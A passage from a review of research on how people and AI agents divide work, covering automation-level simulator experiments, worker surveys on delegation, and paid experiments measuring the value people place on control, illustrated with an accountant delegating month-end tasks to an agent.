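That is higher than the 2.27 averaged by the students who could veto it. On average, those students would have done better without ever using the veto. The machine was better at the task than most of the students, so a rule that made half of them start from its answers raised their scores, while students who were free to choose could give up that benefit. The burden of choosing may therefore explain little of the fixed level's advantage in this experiment.

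Bailey's and Thropp's experiments thus point to different problems. Bailey's students were worse off for having to choose, whatever they chose. Thropp's students may have chosen badly because they overrated themselves. Many commented that they generally trusted their own decisions and found the machine's suggestions reassuring. A designer could ease the first problem by asking people less often. That would not help with the second, which calls for showing people how their accuracy compares with the machine's.

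### What people gain from control

A 2012 experiment by Sauer, Kao and Wastell had results more favorable to letting operators choose their level of automation. They trained 36 people for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then tested them for four hours, with loud noise for part of the time to cause stress. One group set the level of automation themselves. For another group, events in the process triggered the changes, and for a third, a drop in the operator's performance did.

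None of the three arrangements clearly produced better performance. But people who set their own level managed the system more actively and had more confidence in themselves than either other group. Those whose performance triggered changes in automation reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson suggests that these operators may worry about "being taken over" when they perform poorly.

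This seems to contradict Bailey and colleagues, who found that people's workload increased when they chose the level of automation themselves. But the two experiments had different comparison groups, and a machine that steps in because someone is doing badly may be more stressful than one that responds to their brain signals or follows a schedule. Bailey's participants also had just a 20-minute practice session, and people with three hours of training may find it much less effort to decide when they need help.

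If performance stays the same, greater confidence alone means little, since someone can be confident and wrong. Active management is more valuable, because an operator who is already adjusting the system is better placed to notice that something has changed. Still, with 36 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance in either direction. It is better evidence than Thropp's comparison in one respect, because all the groups took part in the same experiment. Together, these studies give little reason to think that choice improves performance, but some reason to think that people work differently and with more engagement when they can choose.

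Johnson's review pools 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 and finds that changing the level of automation during the work improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60), compared with fixed automation or none. Workload fell by about 0.50 standard deviations (0.25 to 0.75), and trust rose by about 0.40 standard deviations. Benefits were strongest when the operator's state, such as their workload, triggered the change, and weakest and least consistent when their performance triggered it.

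These averages can't show whether the system or the user should change the level of automation, because Johnson included studies of both kinds. All the figures are approximate, and Johnson ranks the triggers without giving any figures. Johnson also attributes the lack of a performance benefit in the 2012 experiment to a low-stress setting, although its participants worked in noise as well as in quiet. The review is reasonable evidence that a flexible division of work can outperform a rigid one, but weak evidence on whether people should set the division themselves.

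### Letting the machine suggest and the person decide

A system can combine adaptive and adaptable automation by detecting when a change might help and leaving the decision to the person. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested this with 40 people who had no experience of air traffic control. As in the study by Kaber and colleagues, participants cleared simulated aircraft while monitoring a gauge. In one session, the computer imposed changes of mode based on their performance on the gauge. In another, it only suggested them. During the periods of automation, participants did significantly better at the main task when the computer had suggested the change than when it had imposed it.

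Clamann expected suggestions to do harm when the automation was helping with analysis or decisions, because considering them would take up thought that the task needed, but found no evidence of this. The kind of work did matter in itself, though. Kaber and colleagues found that people adapted better to automation that came and went when it helped them find aircraft or carry out actions than when it helped them analyse the situation or decide what to do. For the accountant, this would be a reason to let the agent's share of the receipt-gathering vary with her workload, but keep a stable arrangement for deciding which expenses to query.

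In Montgomery's second experiment, with 18 students, the computer sounded a tone when it was time to hand over the gauges or take them back, and the student pressed the key to switch. If a student ignored the tone and performance stayed poor, the mode display changed from white to blue, then green, yellow and red. Students caught 90% of the high gauges with these prompts, compared with 95% when the computer took over by itself and 86% when they decided without prompts. They used automation less with prompts than when the computer took over. The prompts seem to have given students a good part of the benefit of machine switching while leaving them in charge.

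Montgomery also varied how soon the computer acted. In some sessions it acted as soon as performance crossed a threshold, and in others it waited to see whether performance kept getting worse. Waiting cut the average number of display updates spent in automation from 57 to 45, and the share of high gauges caught fell only from 93.1% to 91.5%. A brief lapse often corrects itself, so an agent that offered to take over the matching every time the accountant paused would be tiresome and quite often wrong about whether she needed help.

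### Choosing how much of the reasoning to see

People can also choose how much they see of the reasoning behind a machine's advice. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, report two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in which an automated adviser that was right 80% of the time recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. At the low level of transparency, students saw how much weight the adviser gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. At the high level, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle, which could reveal its mistakes. For a third of the missions, they could choose the level.

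Students could see extra information without penalty or added loading time, but they chose to for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Their choices varied widely. In the second experiment, 24% of students never asked for the extra information and 14% always did.

In the first experiment, students asked for more information on missions that looked hard. They rated the difficulty of these missions at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for missions on which they settled for less. The cost of a mistake made almost no difference. Students chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions, where a mistake cost them more of their bonus, and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An accountant who behaved this way would check the agent's working on a confusing reconciliation, but would approve a simple-looking letter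 accusing someone of padding their expenses without checking the working behind it.

Students were no more accurate when they could choose the level than when it was fixed, although Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that people would study information more carefully if they had asked for it. Students rated their workload higher when they had the choice in the first experiment, but not in the second, which measured workload after every mission. In the second experiment, they trusted the adviser slightly more when they could choose than when they always had the low level.

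There may have been little to gain, because even the fixed high level didn't clearly improve accuracy in these two experiments. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined them with four earlier ones, more information did help overall, because it made people more willing to accept good advice. It didn't make them better at rejecting bad advice, which is the main reason to ask to see an agent's working.

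### From the simulator to the office

Simulations are good at separating causes that occur together in ordinary work. Office workers who give an agent more freedom may also be busier, more experienced or more trusting, so it is hard to tell what effect the freedom itself had. Bailey and colleagues could isolate the effect of control by giving both people in each pair identical help but letting only one of them control it. The drawback they found comes from the limits of attention, which are the same for accountants as for students.

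That drawback is probably smaller in an office. Bailey's participants had to decide about automation while steering, pumping fuel and watching for failures, whereas the accountant can decide how to divide the month-end work before she starts it. The finding is more relevant to approval prompts that interrupt her other work, and it is a reason to settle as much as possible in advance.

The pooled analysis also gives some support to that approach. If nearly everyone has a favourite level and seldom leaves it, an agent could ask once and rarely need to ask again. But those operators worked in the same simulated environment throughout, while the accountant's four month-end jobs differ a great deal. The students who used OpenClaw wanted far more say over an email to a professor than over a search for a file. A favourite level for each kind of action is therefore more plausible than one for everything.

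The experiments provide much less evidence about whether people would learn to choose well at work. Tatasciore's students found out after every mission whether they and the adviser had been right, but the accountant may not hear for months, or ever, that the agent named the wrong employee in a letter. The machines in the simulations also had a fixed reliability, whereas an agent's may change with its next update, so a level of automation that suited her in March could be too low or too high by June.

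Most participants in these experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks, with no clients or professional reputation at stake. Kaber and colleagues describe a 1997 study of experienced air traffic controllers, whose workload rose less when automation came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or always off. But the traffic triggered the automation, and the controllers did not choose when to use it.

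A score also measures only part of what a person may reasonably want from control. Judged by d′, Thropp's students should have left the machine alone, and losing the ability to tell a line shown for an eighth of a second from one shown for a quarter would have harmed nobody. But the accountant has to answer for the books and may need to reconcile them herself one day, so she could have good reasons to keep some of the matching even if she knows the agent is more accurate. To test whether people also value control for its own sake, economists have made them pay for it.

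The simulations also differ from work with an agent in that their operators stayed at the screen throughout and could hand over only part of the job in front of them. The accountant can give an agent the whole month-end close and leave while it works.

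## Surveys of what people want to keep and what they want to delegate

In a survey, people state which tasks they would keep and which they would delegate to an agent. Researchers can ask about a job as large as the month-end close without having an agent that can do it. Questions also take little effort to write, so one survey can cover hundreds of tasks, while a simulator covers one. But respondents never have to work under the division they describe, and their answers depend on how the researchers word the questions.

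Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan set out an early framework in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, but What AI Should Do* (2019). In Wheeler and colleagues' summary, motivation, difficulty, risk and trust together determine which tasks people are willing to hand over. The Fitts list does not include motivation. For example, an accountant who enjoys querying odd expenses has a reason to keep doing it even if an agent does it better.

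### How much people would hand over

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks and put the answers in a database called WORKBank. They took the tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves.

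Each worker first gave a short spoken interview about their job, their tools, how they did their three most time-consuming tasks, and how they imagined using AI. For each task, they then rated how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoyed doing it. After that, they rated how much they would want an AI to do it, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely"). The earlier steps were meant to produce considered answers, so these ratings may be closer than a quick poll's to how people would divide the work after reflection.

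The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Tax preparers gave 5.00 to scheduling appointments with clients, and payroll clerks gave 4.60 to recording corrections to people's pay. Travel clerks gave only 1.50 to tracing lost baggage, and editors gave 1.60 to writing articles. In the arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

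Accountants and auditors gave just 1.75 to a task much like our accountant's reconciliations, but the O\*NET description of that task covers preparing, examining or analysing accounting records to check that they are accurate and complete. An accountant who is happy to let an agent prepare the records but wants to examine them herself has to give one rating for both.

Wheeler and colleagues asked a similar question about everyday life as well as work. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine domains. Everyone rated one randomly chosen scenario per domain, so differences between domains can't come from differences in who answered. Respondents imagined an AI that could do the whole task and said how much of it they would want the AI to do, from none (0) to all (4).

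| Domain | One of its five tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Organising receipts for reimbursement | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
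| Creative work | Drafting and revising stories | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Writing a journal | 1.51 |

Across all domains, people wanted the AI to do "a lot" or all of the task in 41% of answers, and none of it in 16%. For mental health, 32% of answers were "none". People also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. In personal finance, 17% wanted to hand over everything and 19% nothing, so an agent that did a moderate amount of the work, based on the average of 2.07, would disappoint both groups.

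The two surveys gave fairly similar results for work. The workplace average of 1.96 equals 2.96 on WORKBank's scale, where slightly under half of the tasks averaged above 3. In both surveys, the typical work task falls near "moderate", despite different samples and more than a year between them. Wheeler's respondents were unusually favorable to AI, though. About 62% viewed it positively and more than half used a chatbot or similar tool at least daily, so other Americans might want to delegate less.

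### Why people delegate or refuse

Shao and colleagues gave workers a list of reasons whenever they rated their wish to have a task automated at 3 or more. Workers most often chose freeing up time for higher-value work (69% of cases), followed by the task's repetitiveness and better quality (47% each) and stress (26%). The top reason is also the most flattering one on the list, and the ratings don't show what workers would do with the time.

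Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation they thought might put them out of work (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, so many workers would still hand over tasks they enjoy. In the spoken interviews, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of those workers, 45% doubted AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% feared being replaced, and 16% thought AI lacked some human quality the work required.

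Wheeler and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the answer differs with each of several such factors when the others stay the same. The regression also adjusted for the domain, the scenario and respondents' background. The table gives the estimated difference on the 0-to-4 scale for a one-point difference in each factor, except prior use, which is a yes-or-no question.

| Factor | Difference in automation wanted | 95% confidence interval |
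|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent for this task | +0.47 | 0.42 to 0.53 |
| Wanting the AI to lead | +0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Having used AI for this task | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Fearing a less fulfilling life | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Privacy concern | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.04 |

Trust has by far the strongest association. The model predicts a difference of 1.9 points, almost half the scale, between someone who doesn't trust the agent at all and someone who trusts it completely. The predicted difference between people with the least and most fear of a less fulfilling life is only 0.3 points. That fear still matters because it persists among people who trust the agent equally, and a more reliable agent would not remove it.

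Respondents rated their trust in an agent to complete a task a few questions after saying how much of that task they wanted it to do. The two questions are nearly the same, and people like to be consistent, so the result doesn't establish that raising trust by one point would make people delegate 0.47 points more. The role of prior use is also ambiguous, because trying AI on a task may make people want to delegate it, or people who already wanted to delegate it may have been more likely to try AI.

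Once trust and the other factors are known, privacy concern doesn't help to predict how much people want to delegate, even though respondents worried about it, especially in mental health and personal finance. On a five-point scale, their average concern was 3.32 in both, compared with 2.34 in learning. Privacy concern may still matter indirectly, because the model holds trust constant. If worries about personal data make people trust an agent less, and they delegate less as a result, that difference shows up as an effect of trust.

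### Wanting a partner and needing one

To measure what part people want to play alongside an agent, Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale:

- **H1:** the agent does the task alone.
- **H2:** the agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the agent can't complete the task without human input.
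- **H5:** the agent can't function unless a person is involved continuously.

This scale starts from the person's part, unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not a better one. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%), which they read as a wish for partnership with AI. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks mostly chose H2.

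The wording of the question makes this reading doubtful. Workers rated how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is about what the task and the AI require. A worker could believe that an agent needs constant help and wish it didn't, or believe that it needs none and still want to take part.

For our accountant, the difference matters most with the letters to her client. If she chooses H4 for them, she may believe that the agent would sometimes accuse the wrong employee, or she may value the contact with her client. A better agent should change her answer only in the first case. To separate the two reasons, a researcher could ask how involved she would want to be if the agent never made a mistake.

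The reasons workers could give for choosing H3 or above also mix wishes with beliefs about the work. One reason, that the task involves high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control", is a wish. Others, such as the task's need for physical actions or specialist knowledge, are beliefs.

H3 was also the middle of five options, labelled "Moderate Collaboration Needed". Survey respondents without a firm view often choose the middle option, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Operators in the laboratory also preferred intermediate levels of automation, and they had to work at the levels they chose.

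Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts to rate the tasks. Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks, while workers chose a higher level for 47.5% and a lower one for about a quarter. Shao and colleagues warn that the gap could cause friction as AI improves, because workers want more agency than the technology requires. But if both groups were judging how much human involvement was needed, much of the gap may be a disagreement about what agents could do.

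The experts' answers about how much human involvement tasks need are now out of date, because they were rating the agents of early 2025. They thought most tasks needed continuous human involvement in only two occupations, mathematicians and aerospace engineers. The map that Shao and colleagues drew by combining workers' wishes with the experts' ratings is out of date for the same reason. Its "green light" zone held tasks that workers wanted automated and agents could already do, and its "red light" zone held tasks that agents could do but workers wanted to keep. The workers' answers should be less dated, because Shao and colleagues told them, in the question about automation, to imagine an AI that could do the task completely.

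Wheeler and colleagues' survey has the same wording problem. They call one measure "desired collaboration", but respondents rated how much collaboration the task would need to succeed. The average was 3.24 out of 5. Wheeler and colleagues rely partly on this measure to argue that staying involved and handing over work are separate preferences. However, it shows only that believing a task needs a person isn't associated with wanting less automation. It is still unknown whether wanting to be involved is associated with wanting less automation. Their leadership question is better because it asks how much people "would want the AI to take a leading role". The average was 2.65, between "a little" and "a moderate amount".

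### How much a task's average can tell

WORKBank's average ratings for individual tasks are too uncertain to use as a guide to which tasks agents should take over and which they should leave alone. Shao and colleagues collected 7,016 ratings before discarding occupations with too few workers, so the 844 tasks have at most about eight ratings each on average.

Workers who did the same task did not largely agree, so eight may be too few. Shao and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between tasks, after accounting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. The variance between tasks was 0.066 and the remaining variance was 1.254, so only 5% of the total came from the task. The rest came from differences between workers doing the same task and from ordinary noise in their answers.

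Averaging removes some of that noise. With eight ratings per task, the share of the variation in averages that reflects real differences between tasks is roughly:

0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254 ÷ 8) = 0.30

About 70% of the variation in average ratings between tasks is probably due to chance, including who happened to answer. Each task would need about 76 ratings for real differences to account for 80% of the variation. The highest and lowest averages are the least reliable, because chance usually helps push them to the extremes. Tax preparers may well want to delegate their scheduling, but that task's perfect 5.00 average could come from two or three people.

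Shao and colleagues checked whether noise affected their conclusions by picking out 238 tasks on which workers agreed unusually well and whose averages were far from the overall mean. Differences between tasks made up 40% of the variation in this subset, compared with 5% in the full set, and the share of tasks in each zone of the map stayed about the same. The higher percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because selecting tasks this way would raise it even if the original differences were mostly luck.

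Wheeler and colleagues were more cautious. They had nearly 58 ratings per scenario, about seven times as many, and still decided that comparisons between individual tasks would be unreliable. They compared domains instead, each of which had 289 ratings.

WORKBank's overall picture still holds, because it rests on thousands of ratings. But if most tasks are really close to the midpoint, chance will push many of them to one side or the other, so the 46.1% is better evidence of how workers feel in general than of which tasks they want to give up. An agent also couldn't work out what our accountant wants by looking up her occupation, because two accountants' ratings of the same task may easily be further apart than accountants' average ratings of two different tasks.

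### Who has the last word

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work but a person keeps the power to approve or overrule it. Their evidence is mainly what respondents wrote when asked how they would like the AI to do the task. One member of the team sorted 2,156 usable answers into eight overlapping categories. Respondents asked for help or support in 66.2% of the answers, asked the AI to do the task or take an action itself in 48.0%, and asked for both in 25.6%.

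Only 8.8% of answers, about 190, explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for the person. One came from the respondent who wanted an agent to check before confirming any appointment. The larger category, help and support, included answers like "Help me check things and remind me", which don't specify who decides, so it isn't evidence that people want to keep authority.

However, 8.8% probably greatly underestimates how many people want final approval. The question didn't mention approval, and someone describing how an agent should book a flight may assume it will ask before paying. When asked directly, the students who used OpenClaw strongly wanted the agent to check before emailing a professor, but they had just watched it send the email, which probably strengthened that preference.

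The survey's design made it harder to tell whether most people want bounded autonomy. People who wanted the AI to do little or none of a task saw a list of reasons that included wanting more human judgment or oversight. People who wanted it to do a lot saw a different list, without that option, and the claim about bounded autonomy is mostly about this second group. Most people may well want bounded autonomy, but this survey shows only that some mentioned it without being asked.

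### Whether AI reaches the work people value

People may want to keep a task because it means something to them, and many value work for more than the pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that a fifth of workers would stay in their job even if offered up to 120% of their salary as a guaranteed income. Non-financial motives were about as common among low earners as high earners, and among manual workers as office workers. But people who love their job may still want to give up many of its tasks.

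In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well on 33 questions about meaning, such as whether a task was pointless, gave them freedom or helped them build relationships. To cover more of the economy, they had the language model GPT-4o answer as if it were a worker in each occupation, which produced ratings for 10,131 tasks. They also used an index based on patents to sort tasks by how far AI could plausibly perform them or speed them up.

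In the model's ratings, the tasks most exposed to AI scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work, while the less exposed tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. Ranjit and colleagues argue that this contradicts the common view that AI takes the tedious work and leaves people the interesting parts. But they counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so these are tendencies across thousands of tasks and don't show that AI is taking over most enjoyable work.

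Ranjit and colleagues tested how well a language model could stand in for 10,000 workers. The model's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.10 points on average, barely more than workers differed from one another. Adding the model as an extra rater raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.634 to 0.742, a gain of 0.108. But agreement still rose by 0.079 when the researchers shuffled the model's ratings so that they no longer matched the right tasks. Roughly three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on how the model rated particular tasks, though the remainder was statistically significant.

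When the team repeated the main comparison using only people's ratings, six of the seven differences remained. The difference in creativity, one of the paper's headline findings, did not, though with so few tasks the comparison could have missed a real difference. For now, the claim that AI is most likely to reach creative tasks depends on a language model's predictions of what workers would say, while the claims about happiness and freedom have some support from workers themselves.

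In one disagreement, the model rated classifying and recording survey data as a routine procedure with few emotional demands, but a human rater saw creativity and moral judgment in it. A model trained on a lot of writing about jobs may capture their reputation better than what people get out of doing them.

Developers' guesses may be no better. Ranjit and colleagues asked 197 developers what character an AI system should have for the same tasks, and compared their answers with the workers'. Workers wanted systems to be straightforward, while developers favoured politeness, a difference that appeared in both the human and the model's ratings. This finding concerns manners more than the division of work, but it gives developers a reason to ask users before deciding for them.

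Knowing how meaningful a task is also isn't enough to decide who should do it. A task has high exposure if AI could do it or speed it up, and a worker may welcome the speedup but hate having AI do the task. Ranjit and colleagues suggest splitting work into stages, such as brainstorming, structuring and polishing, and letting people mark the stages they want to do themselves. An accountant could then choose the wording of a delicate query while the agent collected the receipts.

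### What the wording and the price leave out

Some survey questions offer answers that differ in both the opinion they express and the tasks they cover. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report a May 2026 poll that asked Americans whether AI undermines people's sense of purpose by replacing them "in most tasks" or helps them find greater purpose by freeing them "from most routine tasks". Respondents chose the first answer by 64% to 36%. But a person could consistently believe both, because losing most tasks is different from losing most routine ones, so the result can't show how many people want to keep their routine work.

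The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the wording, and the same answers could produce opposite headlines. Shao and colleagues counted a task as one that workers wanted automated if its average rating was above "moderately", which gave 46.1% of tasks. The figure would have been about 94% if the cut-off had been "slightly", and 7% if they had required at least "a lot".

Even a well-worded question about how much people want an agent to do doesn't measure how much they care. Wheeler and colleagues also asked respondents what they would pay for an automated version of each task. Travel had the highest average preference for automation, but its median one-off price was only $5. The workplace tasks ranked in the bottom half for automation but had the highest median price, $15. People may be happy for an agent to book their flights without valuing it much, and reluctant to delegate work that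 would be valuable to them if an agent did it.

These prices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay what they offered. In 29% of answers, people would pay nothing for a one-off service, and the highest offer was $200,000.

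## Paid experiments on when people delegate

Economists measure how much people value control by paying them for results. A participant can do a task or hand it over, and earns money for a right answer no matter who gave it. Unlike someone answering a survey, a participant who chooses to keep the task earns less whenever the other party would have done better. If participants know how good each party is, the amount they give up shows how much keeping the task is worth to them.

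### What it costs to keep a task

Suppose an experimenter shows the accountant pairs of entries, one from a bank statement and one from a ledger, and pays £10 for each correct answer about whether they match. She is right 70% of the time, so she can expect £7 a pair. The agent is right 90% of the time, but it charges a fee that varies from pair to pair. If she delegates, she can expect:

(0.9 × £10) − fee

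If she cares only about money, she will delegate whenever the fee is below £2, because that leaves her with more than £7. Suppose she actually keeps the task until the fee drops to 50p. At that fee the agent would earn her £8.50, so she has been turning down as much as £1.50 a pair to make the decision herself:

£8.50 − £7.00 = £1.50

Economists call this sum the control premium. They measure it by varying the terms and finding the point at which a person switches between keeping a decision and delegating it. They usually pay for only a few choices, drawn at random at the end, so participants have a reason to take every choice seriously.

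The £1.50 may reflect overconfidence, though, rather than a desire for control. If the accountant thinks she is right 85% of the time, she expects £8.50 from her own answers, so keeping the task looks profitable to her. An experimenter who records only her choices will mistake this overconfidence for a preference for control.

### The price of control

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated the chances. To maximize their expected earnings based on those estimates, they should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of choices, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets.

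The working paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) describes the procedure, though some of its figures differ. Each participant saw every logic question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person assigned to it would get it right. The payment rules rewarded honest estimates. Participants learned only afterwards that they would choose between pairs of bets, each worth $20 if the answer was right, so they had no reason to distort their estimates to justify a later choice.

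Participants gave up the better bet to keep control mainly when the two bets were close. When their estimates for the two questions were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, although by their own estimates this was the better bet only 53.8% of the time. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the better bet. The accountant might likewise keep the matching while the agent is only slightly better at it, and delegate it once the agent is much better.

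In the experiment by Owens and colleagues, 69 participants made choices that fitted a consistent switching point. By the stricter of two ways of estimating that point, 45 of them had no premium, 18 paid for control and six paid to avoid it. A later experiment by Freundt, Herz and Kopp, *Choosing (not) to choose*, found that a majority valued making their own choices and a substantial minority were averse to it. An agent can therefore infer little about an individual user's preference from an average premium.

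*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people value control without relying on stated beliefs. A participant in charge of a project could make the decisions herself or delegate them to someone else, and she named the least effort she would require from that person before delegating. At that minimum, keeping and delegating the decisions were equally attractive to her. Each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and prizes, and she later valued both lotteries with no decision attached. If control were worth nothing to her, the two values would match. On average, participants valued the lottery from delegating about a sixth more, which was the extra value they required to give up the decision.

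The other party in those experiments was a person, but Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used computer algorithms and told participants so. Fifty people first tried to work out which of two coloured shapes would pay £10. There was no pattern to find, and everyone was right exactly half the time, so a choice was worth £5 on average. Then, on each of 120 new pairs, they could choose for themselves or pay an algorithm to choose, knowing its success rate and its fee. On half of the pairs, a right choice gained £10 and a wrong one gained nothing. On the other half, a right choice lost nothing and a wrong one lost £10.

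Participants delegated only about 29% of the time, though it would have paid to do so half the time. Almost all their mistakes were failures to delegate. They kept the choice 47% of the time when the algorithm was the better option, but delegated only 5% of the time when they should have kept it. The average person switched only when the algorithm was worth £8.15, a premium of £3.15. The premium was £4.18 when the aim was to avoid losing money, so participants were at least as reluctant to delegate when they could only lose, even though delegating could have let them blame someone else.

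Participants thought they had been right 57% of the time. After subtracting what each person believed their own choices were worth, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues put the premiums at £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. Overconfidence therefore explained only about a fifth of the premium for gains and less for losses. Participants also judged fairly accurately how well they had delegated, and the researchers take this as a sign that participants knew they were paying for control.

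These premiums look very large next to a choice worth £5, but they describe the point at which people switched, and most offers were well above or below it. Participants gave up about 70p a choice on average. The correction for overconfidence is also rough, because the researchers asked about accuracy only once, at the end, and for all the shapes together. Someone who had spent an hour looking for rules and had a strong hunch about one pair would seem to be paying for control when they were really betting on the hunch. Owens and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about accuracy on every question.

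### People who misjudge themselves

The accountant's willingness to delegate might depend more on whether she knows which entries she gets wrong than on how much she values control. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2018 experiment that tested this. People sorted 100 photographs into categories, such as breeds of dog, choosing from ten options for each. They earned five cents for each correct answer. Some were told the overall accuracy of an image classifier and could then pass it any photograph, earning the same five cents if it answered correctly.

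| Who did the sorting | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, delegating to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate did worse than they would have by delegating everything. The AI gained ten percentage points in accuracy by following a simple rule of passing to people any photograph for which its confidence was below their average accuracy. The researchers calculated this gain afterwards by pairing the AI with people who had sorted every photograph. The resulting accuracy was close to the 89.9% that a perfect division of the photographs would have achieved.

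Among the easier photographs, people delegated more as the difficulty rose. Among the harder ones, where help was most useful, delegation had no relation to difficulty. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that people delegated poorly because they dislike machines.

In a second experiment, with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues advised one group to delegate every photograph they weren't fully certain about. For another group, the software delegated automatically based on how certain people said they were. Delegation rose sharply in both groups, so people were willing to use the AI. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points in the first group, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.7 in the second. Even a good rule helped little, because it depended on people's judgment of their own knowledge.

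People could partly judge their own accuracy. Of the photographs they kept, they got 87% right when they were most certain and 43% when they were least certain. But the AI's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. Its confidence scores implied that it would get about 77 of the 100 photographs right, which matched its actual result.

Current AI systems are far better at recognising images than this one, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The finding about people is probably less dated. If the accountant can't tell which of the difficult entries she is likely to get wrong, she can still say which ones she wants to keep, but her answer won't divide the work well. But as an agent becomes better than her at nearly all of them, her choice of which to keep matters less, and whether she will delegate at all matters more.

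### A small power to change the answer

People are much more willing to use an algorithm if they can alter its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict how real high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, given nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, and their bonus depended on accuracy. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

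In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions, 73% did. The people who could make changes also predicted more accurately and earned more, because more of them used the model, not because of the changes they made. The people who rejected the model made the largest errors.

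The second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's predictions. 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust them at all, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't reduce an average error of 17.5 by much, and people with that option used only about 1.3 of the 2 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control but weren't looking for more of it. In a third study, people who had been able to modify the model's predictions were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

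This is encouraging for a designer who wants people to benefit from a good model, but it also shows how easily a product could satisfy people's wish for control without giving them meaningful control. If the accountant's software let her change the greeting in each client letter but not the accusation in the second paragraph, she might feel that the letters were hers and delegate more readily. Her decision to delegate would then be poor evidence of how much say she wanted over what matters.

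### When the other party is a recent AI model

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 still find that people keep work that a better performer could do. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, that measured how willing the same participants were to delegate to an AI and to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Their reluctance to delegate to an AI may therefore be mostly a reluctance to let anyone else decide, rather than distrust of algorithms.

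In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. They had help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model the researchers had set up to bargain better than people do. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help. An "Advisor" suggested a move, a "Coach" commented on the move the player had in mind, and a "Delegate" made the move itself. On any turn, players could ignore the AI and act alone.

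Participants preferred the Advisor (44%) to the Delegate (19%), but only the Delegate significantly increased the groups' total earnings. All three games used the same model, and in each its proposals created more value than the players' own. But with the Advisor and the Coach, players rewrote or ignored the model's proposals and gradually returned to the trades people make without help.

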